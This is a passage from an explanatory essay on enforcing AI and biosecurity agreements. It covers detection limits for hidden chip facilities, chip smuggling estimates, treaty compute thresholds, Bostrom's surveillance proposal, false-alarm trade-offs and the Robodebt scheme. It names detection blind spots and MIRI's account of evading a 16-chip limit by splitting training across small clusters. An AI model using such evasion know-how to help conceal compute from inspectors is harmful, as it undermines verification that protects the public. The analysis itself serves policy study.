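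The fall in d′ from 3 to 2 is made up, and small projects are not always harder to notice. Sixteen H100 chips running constantly draw about 16 kilowatts, or 11,700 kilowatt-hours a month. That is four times the level at which Sacramento police recently started asking for customers' names. The chips would stand out in most houses, but probably not in an office building. How much a project stands out depends on what else people do in the same kind of space, and there is some evidence about this for AI chip installations of several sizes.

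### How small a computing facility can searchers find?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three sub-problems. The first is to prevent escape from the control regime, which means stopping chips in monitored facilities from being used in ways that break the rules. Inspectors, cameras and power meters can help, and cutting the building's power is a last resort. The second is to prevent uncontrolled acquisition by making sure every new chip goes from the factory to a monitored facility. The third is to detect hidden capacity, the existing chips that nobody has declared.

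They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as projects get smaller, because inspectors have to pick out an unknown building from all the others, and small facilities look ordinary. The other two tasks deal with chips that inspectors already know about, so a lower threshold makes them more expensive but does not by itself make them impossible.

| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Power use | Typical cooling | Harmless places with similar readings |
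|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses |

Data centers are recognizable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs the cooling of a much larger one. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of large towers beside a small building is conspicuous. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive cooling.

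These building surveys also give a rough idea of how strong each sign is. Central chillers appear on 3% of US commercial buildings. If every facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents had one, seeing a chiller would multiply the odds that a building holds such a facility by about 33. That is useful, but it would still leave about 180,000 of the country's roughly six million commercial buildings under suspicion. Packaged air-conditioning units appear on 43% of buildings, so seeing one would multiply the odds by at most 2.3 and leave about 2.6 million buildings under suspicion.

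Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a computer program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Because the sample included only four small facilities, the true detection rate for them could still be as high as about 50%. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the program's false-alarm rate, so the number of harmless buildings a worldwide search would flag is unknown.

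Electricity records have a similar weakness. A utility can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but many factories have one. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Combining power records with satellite images may help less than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. They describe the two sources as independent, so that using both narrows the search more than either alone, but a refrigerated warehouse would look suspicious in both because it has a lot of cooling equipment, which uses a lot of steady power.

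The remaining methods have their own limits:

- Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they still see only the outside of a building, and a government can refuse to let them fly over.
- Listening to network traffic reveals little, since most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the facility.
- Sensors for sound and vibration have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but not search a country.
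- Informants and public documents get scarcer as facilities shrink, because fewer people work there and fewer outsiders take an interest.

They find that facilities nobody has tried to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Concealment weakens every method. They conclude that searchers could not rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

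This analysis of methods was not tested in a field trial with searchers looking for hidden facilities. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single study of public information, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. However, Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical limits. A government could defeat a search by refusing to share its utilities' records, even if a site had enough chips to be noticed.

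### Chips that nobody has located

Tracing a chip to its owner is much easier than finding the building it is in. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. But its catalog of large data centers accounts for only about 15% of the chips, or some three million. The catalog relied on public sources and covered only very large sites, so a government with legal powers could presumably locate far more.

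Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Some of the missing chips were smuggled into China, to which the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's computing stock and a third of China's.

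Epoch AI started its estimate of chip smuggling with indictments and press investigations, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of allegedly diverted or missing chips. Two cases account for nearly 90% of these, so small shipments hardly appear in the record. The researchers then guessed what share of all smuggling had been uncovered. Their central guess was about a quarter, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total depends heavily on this share. Ignoring false allegations, 300,000 known chips would imply 375,000 in total if 80% of smuggling had been uncovered, but three million if only 10% had.

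A separate estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and the volume each one handled, was about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates depend on rough guesses about activity that people were trying to hide.

Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, offers a much more hopeful figure. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to blogger Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Most are in enormous data centers, and the countries would trace the others through sales records from companies such as Nvidia. Alexander helped write Plan A, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

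The 98.5% is a forecast of what two cooperating governments could do. Epoch AI has already traced 78% using public information, but to owners rather than locations. The two figures are compatible, but nobody has shown that the gap between them can be closed.

How much the remaining 1.5% matters depends on how many chips a dangerous project needs. The table divides three estimates of stray chips by project size, treating every chip as one H100. The estimates overlap, so adding them would count some chips twice.

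| Illustration: chips needed per project | Most projects possible with 1.5% of today's chips (303,000) | With Epoch AI's smuggled chips (660,000) | With one million unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 66 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 303 | 660 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3,030 | 6,600 | 10,000 |
| 16 | 18,900 | 41,300 | 62,500 |

Locating 98.5% of chips could be nearly sufficient if a dangerous project needs 100,000 of them, because the remaining chips could support at most three such projects. If a project needs only 16 chips, there could be thousands of projects, and locating 98.5% could be nearly useless. These counts are upper limits, since most of the unlocated chips probably run ordinary commercial software.

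The AI Futures Project accepts the leftover 1.5% of the world's chips because it expects dangerous AI to need a lot of computing power. It calculates that a secret project with that share would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves very rapidly. The calculation is for a deal made in the late 2020s, when that share would be many more than 303,000 chips.

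Alexander thinks the plan has a time limit because chips and algorithms keep improving. He argues that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He does not define "academic-grade". If it means a university cluster with a few hundred chips, his claim fits the evidence on detection, since searches already struggle at 1,000 chips. But "impossible" is too strong if governments have kept track of new chips and few unregistered ones still work.

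### Why the proposed threshold is 16 chips

A draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book that argues against building superhuman AI, would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Its notes give several reasons for this limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. At 50% of their maximum speed, which is realistic but optimistic, the chips would take 7.3 days to complete a training run of 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins.

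Small clusters are relatively safe because of that second figure, which would shrink if algorithms improved. If a new method needed only a tenth of the computing for the same result, 16 chips could do in ten weeks what now takes them two years. The draft treaty also bans some AI research, partly to prevent this, and its notes say the threshold might have to fall to eight chips.

According to the notes, clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and those of 10,000 are probably fairly easy, but it is unclear whether those of 1,000 could be found, and finding those below 100 would be seriously difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates are very similar, though both sets are judgments about much the same evidence. The smallest facility that searchers could find with much confidence is therefore more than 600 times the size of the proposed threshold. For clusters between those two sizes,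 a government would have to rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians and police investigations, and other countries would have to trust that it was really looking.

An agreement could instead ban only what inspectors can detect. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions this precedent and suggests starting with the largest data centers and adding smaller ones in stages, but warns that the delay could give countries time to hide chips.

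The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, used the same 16-chip limit in its own proposed agreement, then found that a violator might evade it by spreading one training run over many small clusters, each below the limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a revised definition that also counts clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if their computing power is below the limit. MIRI estimates that with this change, evasion costs nearly twice as much and a violator needs five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

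Spreading a project out also gives inspectors more chances to find part of it. Suppose a project needed about 1,000 chips and used 63 rooms with 16 in each. If every room had an independent 6% chance of detection, inspectors would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. That chance would be lower if the rooms shared a good disguise. Inspectors would also have to prove that the rooms were connected, because a single small cluster is legal and its owner could deny any connection to the others.

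MIRI expects a large operation of this kind to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, so MIRI also relies on whistleblowers and inspections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper on the same problem, adds chip tracking and forensic accounting. Such measures suit a project with many sites and workers, but would do much less against one that needed only a single room and a few people.

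### From specialized laboratories to ordinary rooms

A dangerous biological project may already fit in one room. AI developers currently need large numbers of chips for their most capable systems, which gives inspectors something large to look for, but dangerous biology has no similar minimum.

High-containment labs are easier to monitor, since the same inspectors could visit every known BSL-3 lab more than five times a year. These labs also leave traces before anyone works in them, because filtered air and low pressure require specialist builders and equipment. A project in an ordinary room leaves no such traces. If each of the million labs had ten rooms and the d′ for a room was 2, inspectors would detect about 19% of hidden projects.

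Benchtop DNA synthesizers add to the problem because a lab that prints its own DNA leaves no order records. Unless the machine screens or reports what it prints, inspectors would have to rely on signs such as chemical deliveries, which many harmless labs also receive.

This shift is far from complete, because the advanced machines are still expensive and rare. But monitoring them would miss a group that got its DNA another way, since the remaining steps of a weapons project use equipment found in thousands of ordinary labs.

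### Registering machines at the factory

Inspectors don't need to search for a small machine if someone recorded it when it was made and has tracked it since. A registered chip is as easy to find in a cupboard as in a warehouse if the record is right. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names control over the movement of AI hardware as one of the main ways to verify an agreement, along with changes to the hardware's design.

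This works best for new AI chips because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, that three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could record every chip and follow it to a monitored data center. If a factory refused, other countries could try to cut off its supplies. A secret factory would be much larger than the computer rooms it supplied, at least with today's technology.

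Registration makes false alarms much easier to handle, though it does not remove them. Suppose inspectors check the location of all 20.2 million chips once a year, and clerical errors make 0.1% of them appear to be missing. That would produce about 20,200 false alarms, almost exactly as many as the inspectors in the illustration can check. Most would take minutes to resolve, since someone could find the chip or the receipt for its disposal. If a thief took 16 chips, all 16 would be on the list of missing chips too. The inspectors would learn of nearly every theft, whereas a search among 100 million rooms with a d′ of 2 would find 6% of projects.

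However, inspectors who discover that a chip is missing still don't know where it went. Epoch AI describes press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which left 50,000 unexplained. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them were smuggled.

The smuggling cases are only a partial test of registration, because sellers kept records of their customers but nobody tracked each chip to a building, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China. A shared register with China's cooperation could work much better. The cases show that the recorded buyer may not be the final user, so someone has to keep checking after the sale.

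Those checks bring back some of the intrusion that registration was supposed to avoid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two ways to confirm where chips are. Inspectors could visit data centers, which could start immediately but would require access, or the chips could report their own location. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* cite an estimate that secure monitoring features built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and report little progress since that estimate.

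A chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is doing, so Plan A would let auditors monitor the work in registered data centers. *AI 2040*, an essay criticizing the plan, objects that this would give governments the technical means to read almost everything people do with AI. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use were private. Either way, inspectors might see far more data even though they would enter fewer rooms.

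Registration at manufacture also does nothing about chips sold before it began. If all new chips are registered, the search for old ones has to succeed only once, at the start of an agreement, and any chips still hidden will gradually fail. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, about 106,000 of 303,000 hidden chips would still work after ten years. But if the computing needed for a given result halved every two years, those 106,000 could produce 11 times as much as the whole stock could at the start. Waiting for old chips to fail is therefore safe only if algorithms improve slowly or the improvements don't reach the people hiding the chips.

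Political agreement may be the largest obstacle. Plan A gives a 5% to 20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox. Without the main chip-making countries, a register would have gaps from the start.

Goods that many companies make and millions of people own are much harder to register. Gamers resell graphics cards, give them away and forget them in drawers. If a register covered 100 million cards and 1% of its entries went wrong each year, inspectors would have a million discrepancies to resolve, 50 times their capacity. They could ignore small discrepancies, but then they would miss a project that needed only a few cards.

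In biology, registration would work for only some machines. The forecasters working with the Institute for Progress expected makers to sell only about 92 advanced synthesizers by 2030, few enough for inspectors to visit every one each month. Someone would have to track down the older models through past sales records and second-hand dealers. Freezers, incubators and centrifuges are even more widespread, and owning one is almost no evidence of what a lab is doing.

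Living material is even harder to track. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice that some is missing, because a store that loses 8 kilograms stays 8 kilograms short. But bacteria multiply, so a lab can give away part of a sample and regrow what it lost. An inventory of dangerous pathogens can show which labs are supposed to have them, but a correct count doesn't prove that no other lab or person has them.

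## How many false alarms are worth accepting to stop a catastrophe?

If a dangerous project fits in one room, inspectors may have to investigate a huge number of innocent people to find it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed project would do. If it could kill millions of people, even millions of false alarms might seem acceptable. Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for monitoring on this scale.

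### Bostrom's argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would have used it, and governments could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world.

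His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He describes today's world by three features:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
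- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people. If each could destroy a city, civilization would not survive.

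Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He also considers milder responses, such as keeping discoveries secret, restricting materials and threatening punishment. None of them would work against every black ball, because other scientists can rediscover a secret, the materials may already be everywhere, and some attackers don't care about being caught. He concludes that if a single person can cause a catastrophe, governments need to be able to see and stop almost anyone who starts preparing one.

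### The surveillance system he describes

Bostrom illustrates what this might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Both names are deliberately ironic. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an official reviews the recording and can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a drone or the police.

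He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money by preventing ordinary crime. But the $140 is hypothetical, and he gives no false-alarm rate, which could greatly change the cost.

Suppose each review takes five minutes and the system raises one false alarm per person per year. Reviewing those eight billion alarms would take about 417,000 full-time officials, whose pay would use a small part of the budget. With one false alarm per person per day, the reviews would take about 152 million officials. At $50,000 each, they would cost $7.6 trillion a year, nearly seven times the budget. Even at the lower rate, if 8,000 would-be attackers each triggered one alarm a year, only one alarm in a million would be real.

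One idea Bostrom discusses is to send anonymized recordings to 100 random citizens and forward a case to the authorities only if at least ten find it suspicious. If each citizen had an independent 5% chance of suspecting a harmless recording, about 3% of harmless recordings would still reach the authorities. The real share could be higher, because all 100 people would see the same misleading scene and their judgments wouldn't be independent.

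He also describes a government that jails anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter would have strong public support after several cities had been destroyed. He does not recommend this policy, and his notes mention gentler options, such as denying suspects access to dangerous equipment or making only people on a watch list wear the tags.

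### When is an investigation worth its cost?

Decision theory offers a simple way to weigh false alarms against missed threats. Let *p* be the probability that a lab is dangerous, *C* the cost of a needless investigation and *L* the loss if inspectors miss a real project. If they investigate, they waste *C* with probability 1 − *p*. If they don't, they lose *L* with probability *p*. Investigating is better when

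*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

This version assumes that an investigation always stops a real project and ignores the cost of investigating one, which is tiny compared with *L*.

Suppose a needless investigation costs $10,000 and a missed project causes $1 trillion of damage. Investigating a lab is then worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 1 in 100 million. In the illustration, a lab picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance, a thousand times that threshold. Searching every lab would cost $10 billion and prevent an expected $10 trillion of damage.

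Under this rule, inspectors would search a lab whether or not it raised an alarm in the earlier test with 99% detection, because even a lab that raised no alarm would have about ten times the threshold probability of being dangerous. They would skip a lab only if evidence cut its odds of being dangerous by a factor of about 1,000.

This rule suggests how many inspectors to hire, unlike the earlier limit, which was based on inspectors' time. At 40 hours per lab, searching all one million labs every year would take 25,000 inspectors, compared with 500 for the 20,000 investigations assumed before.

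### Which assumptions justify searching everyone?

The case for searching every lab depends on several numbers that nobody knows. The table changes them one or two at a time.

| Illustration: assumptions | Expected damage prevented | Cost of searching every lab |
|---|---|---|
| Ten projects, each causing $1 trillion of damage unless a search stops it | $10 trillion | $10 billion |
| A 1% chance of one project, otherwise none | $10 billion | $10 billion |
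| Ten projects, but only one in 1,000 would succeed and a search stops half | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| As in the previous row, but a success causes $500 trillion of damage | $2.5 trillion | $10 billion |
| Ten projects as in the top row, and the search program adds a 1% chance of a $1,000 trillion tyranny | $10 trillion | About $10 trillion |

Whether to search depends on the base rate. The search breaks even if there is a 1% chance that one project exists anywhere among the million labs, or 1 in 100 million per lab. Someone who puts the overall chance at 5% would search every lab, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would search none without further evidence. Few people could defend one of these figures over the other. If the ten projects could be in any of two billion homes, the chance per home would be 1 in 200 million, which is below the break-even point. Searching every home at $10,000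 each would cost $20 trillion to prevent $10 trillion of damage.

**The chance that a search prevents the damage.** Most groups that attempt a biological weapon might fail even if no one inspects them. A search can also miss a project or happen before it starts. If one project in 1,000 would succeed and searches stop half of those, searching a dangerous lab prevents an average of $500 million in damage instead of $1 trillion. The threshold for searching a lab rises to about a 1 in 50,000 chance that it is dangerous, so inspectors should not search a lab chosen at random. They should still search a lab flagged by the 99% test, because it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. Searching only the flagged labs would cost about $100 million and prevent nearly $5 billion in damage.

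A loss of a trillion dollars is small compared with the devastation Bostrom has in mind. Halving world output for ten years would cost more than $500 trillion. With a loss that large, searching every lab is worthwhile again, even if few dangerous projects would succeed. Because a large enough loss can justify almost any search, much of the disagreement is about how likely such a loss is.

The $10,000 per lab might cover an inspector's time and a few lost days of work, but it leaves out the fear of being searched and the loss of confidential research. Including these would barely change the result in the top row, because the cost per lab would have to reach about $10 million to cancel the benefit. The possibility of abuse matters more. If building the search program added a 1% chance of a lasting tyranny, and people valued avoiding that tyranny at $1,000 trillion, the expected harm would be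 $10 trillion, as much as the search prevents. These numbers are invented too, but leaving abuse out amounts to assuming that its expected cost is zero.

Bostrom's imagined government is far more reluctant to jail people than the rule would suggest. Its 1% threshold for jailing someone implies that letting a real attacker go free is only 99 times as bad as jailing an innocent person. If an attack would kill a million people, and jailing an innocent person is as bad as killing one, the rule would set the threshold at about 1 in a million. Even people frightened by the loss of several cities might refuse to jail people on such a small probability.

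### How many people want a catastrophe?

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay criticizing Bostrom's proposal, argues that few people want a global catastrophe and even fewer have the skills and means to cause one. Governments may be able to negotiate with terrorists who have political goals. They cannot bargain with people who want destruction for its own sake, but such people are rarer and perhaps less competent. The essay also points out that such catastrophes have not happened so far, so either they are harder to cause than they seem, the people who want them are not very capable, or existing precautions work better than expected.

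In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see data supporting the common claim that technology is letting ever smaller groups do more damage, whether through guns, germs, hacking or anything similar. He also worries that extreme cases make a poor basis for policy.

Bostrom's paper offers a partial reply. He argues that even halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from a technology that individuals can use for mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be, so devastating civilization might take one attacker, a thousand, or a million. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the full number would be enough to devastate civilization and half would not. If the number needed could fall anywhere in a range spanning three to six factors of ten, with each factor of ten equally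 likely, halving would make the difference in about 5% to 10% of cases.

That answers the point about numbers only if the technology already exists, and it doesn't show that the technology is likely to appear. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) gives a reason not to rely too much on the past. People usually develop new weapons after they understand something well enough to search for them, so scientists could still find a method nobody has stumbled on once they know where to look. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and sees a range of positions in between.

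The number of plotters matters much more in the example of the million labs than in Bostrom's worst case. Each project in the example would cause a separate loss, so searching every lab would prevent half as much damage if there were five projects instead of ten.

### Could the monitoring be worse than the threat?

Even a well-run system could do harm. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that people who know they are being watched avoid unusual ideas and behavior, and that wrongly flagging harmless acts makes this worse. A system that seems to work could also lead governments to neglect other defenses, such as pandemic preparation.

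The larger worry is who controls the system. Once a government has paid for cameras and analysts, it can use them against ordinary crime or peaceful protest at little extra cost. People who want to cause harm would also have a reason to seek jobs inside the system. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a panopticon would probably do more harm than good unless people first find new ways to restrain governments.

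Bostrom agrees that the danger is serious. He writes that surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion, let an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of life, and make people afraid to say anything controversial. He calls a system that is built in advance and kept in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could later switch it on for the wrong reasons. He offers several replies:

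- Designers could require several independent parties to approve each use, and show officials only the information they need. He calls this "structured transparency".
- A careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one that a government would otherwise build in a panic.
- A system of this kind would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond.
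- Even if surveillance did make tyranny more likely, the protection might be worth that risk.

Sharing control is the most practical of these ideas, and it resembles the proposals for checking data centers without revealing their secrets. Nielsen suggests something similar, "provably beneficial surveillance", but only sketches it. Technical limits on access work only while the people in charge respect them, though, and a government that controls the police might change the rules. The claim that a careful system would prevent a worse one is speculative, and a government could also build the careful system first and expand it in the next crisis.

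Bostrom argues that the risk of a black ball is a reason to strengthen surveillance. He doesn't claim that surveillance is best all things considered, though some of his critics imply that he does. Tabarrok accepted this distinction when a commenter raised it. Bostrom also suggests starting with limited steps, such as tracking important biological equipment, monitoring scientists in certain labs and improving protection for whistleblowers. These would cover only some threats but would involve watching far fewer people.

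### Can police search someone they don't suspect?

Many legal systems require police to have some evidence against a particular person or place before a search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "probable cause" for a search warrant. Courts have never defined this as an exact percentage, but a 1 in 100,000 chance that a lab is dangerous would be far too low.

The decision rule treats a search as justified if it prevents enough harm on average. Requiring individual suspicion gives each person some protection even when searching them would benefit everyone else. It also limits what officials can do with a mistaken or dishonest estimate of *L*. Without it, an official could justify searching anyone by describing a terrible enough threat.

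There are exceptions, and they depend more on the purpose of a search than on how often it finds something. In 1990, the US Supreme Court allowed a roadside checkpoint for drunk drivers in Michigan, where police had arrested about 1.6% of the drivers they stopped. In 2000, it rejected drug checkpoints in Indianapolis, where police had arrested people in about 9% of the vehicles they stopped, because the checkpoints' purpose was ordinary crime control. But it added that a suitably limited roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful.

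A search to stop a known, imminent biological attack might therefore be legal even if a permanent program of searching every lab was not. Routine visits to licensed labs would be easier to defend than searches of homes.

Bostrom argues that if one person could kill billions, other countries could not accept a state exempting itself on legal grounds. He writes that a state refusing the necessary controls, even if it did so because its constitution protects privacy, would be a "delinquent" member of the international community. His conclusion follows if the threat is as large as he supposes and only surveillance can stop it. A government that doubts either premise would have good reason to keep its constitutional protections.

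### Who gets the false alarms?

Everyone would benefit from preventing a catastrophe, but the burden of false alarms would fall on the people and labs wrongly flagged. Adding up the benefits and burdens hides this difference.

Pollanen shows that a modest difference in how closely two groups are watched can produce a huge difference in false alarms. He imagines two neighborhoods, each with 100,000 innocent people, and a system that flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 indicators. In the lightly watched neighborhood, each indicator has a 0.5% chance of matching a person by coincidence, for an average of 0.5 matches per person. In the heavily watched one, the chance is 2% and the average is two. The system would wrongly flag about 1,400 people in the first neighborhood and 32,300 in the second, which is more than 20 times as many false alarms from four times as many coincidental matches.

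Pollanen says that only equal surveillance can remove this disparity, not a change in the threshold. This is true if everyone has the same threshold. Raising that threshold from three matches to six would reduce false alarms to about one in the lightly watched neighborhood and 1,660 in the other. Far fewer innocent people would be flagged, but the ratio of false alarms between the neighborhoods would grow to more than 1,000 to 1.

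Separate thresholds could nearly equalize the false-alarm rates. With a threshold of three in the lightly watched neighborhood and six in the heavily watched one, the system would wrongly flag about 1,400 people in the first and 1,660 in the second. But the higher threshold might miss more real threats, and Pollanen does not model detection. Separate rules could also be illegal or politically difficult if the neighborhoods differed by race or religion.

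Labs would differ in the same way. A university that keeps detailed records, publishes its research and orders DNA from companies that screen orders would generate far more data in which a coincidence could look suspicious than a secret lab that bought second-hand equipment with cash. False alarms might therefore fall most heavily on the labs that are easiest to inspect, while monitoring would reveal little about the labs most worth finding.

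### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt, an Australian program to recover welfare overpayments, shows how much harm an automated system can do when officials treat its alarms as proof. It compared people's reported earnings with tax records, but often used "income averaging", which spread income from a longer period evenly across two-week periods. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks. If that person received benefits only while out of work, the system could wrongly flag them for hiding income.

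This error was predictable and affected people with irregular work most. Repeating the calculation would have given the same answer. A payslip or a call to an employer could have corrected the error, but the program had little or no human oversight, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the program had been heavily criticized by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. In 2020, the government canceled every debt that relied even partly on averaging. Some of those people may have owed money, so the number of false alarms is uncertain.

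The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The inquiry linked the program to at least three known suicides. A court approved the latest settlement in June 2026, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

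A lab-monitoring program could avoid the worst of this by investigating each alarm before punishing anyone. Its planners could still underestimate *C*, as the people who ran Robodebt apparently did. An automated debt notice costs very little to send, but compensation alone came to A$112 million in the 2020 settlement and A$475 million in the later one, which together is nearly A$1,500 for each of 400,000 people. That excludes the debts the government repaid, its legal costs and any value placed on the lives lost.
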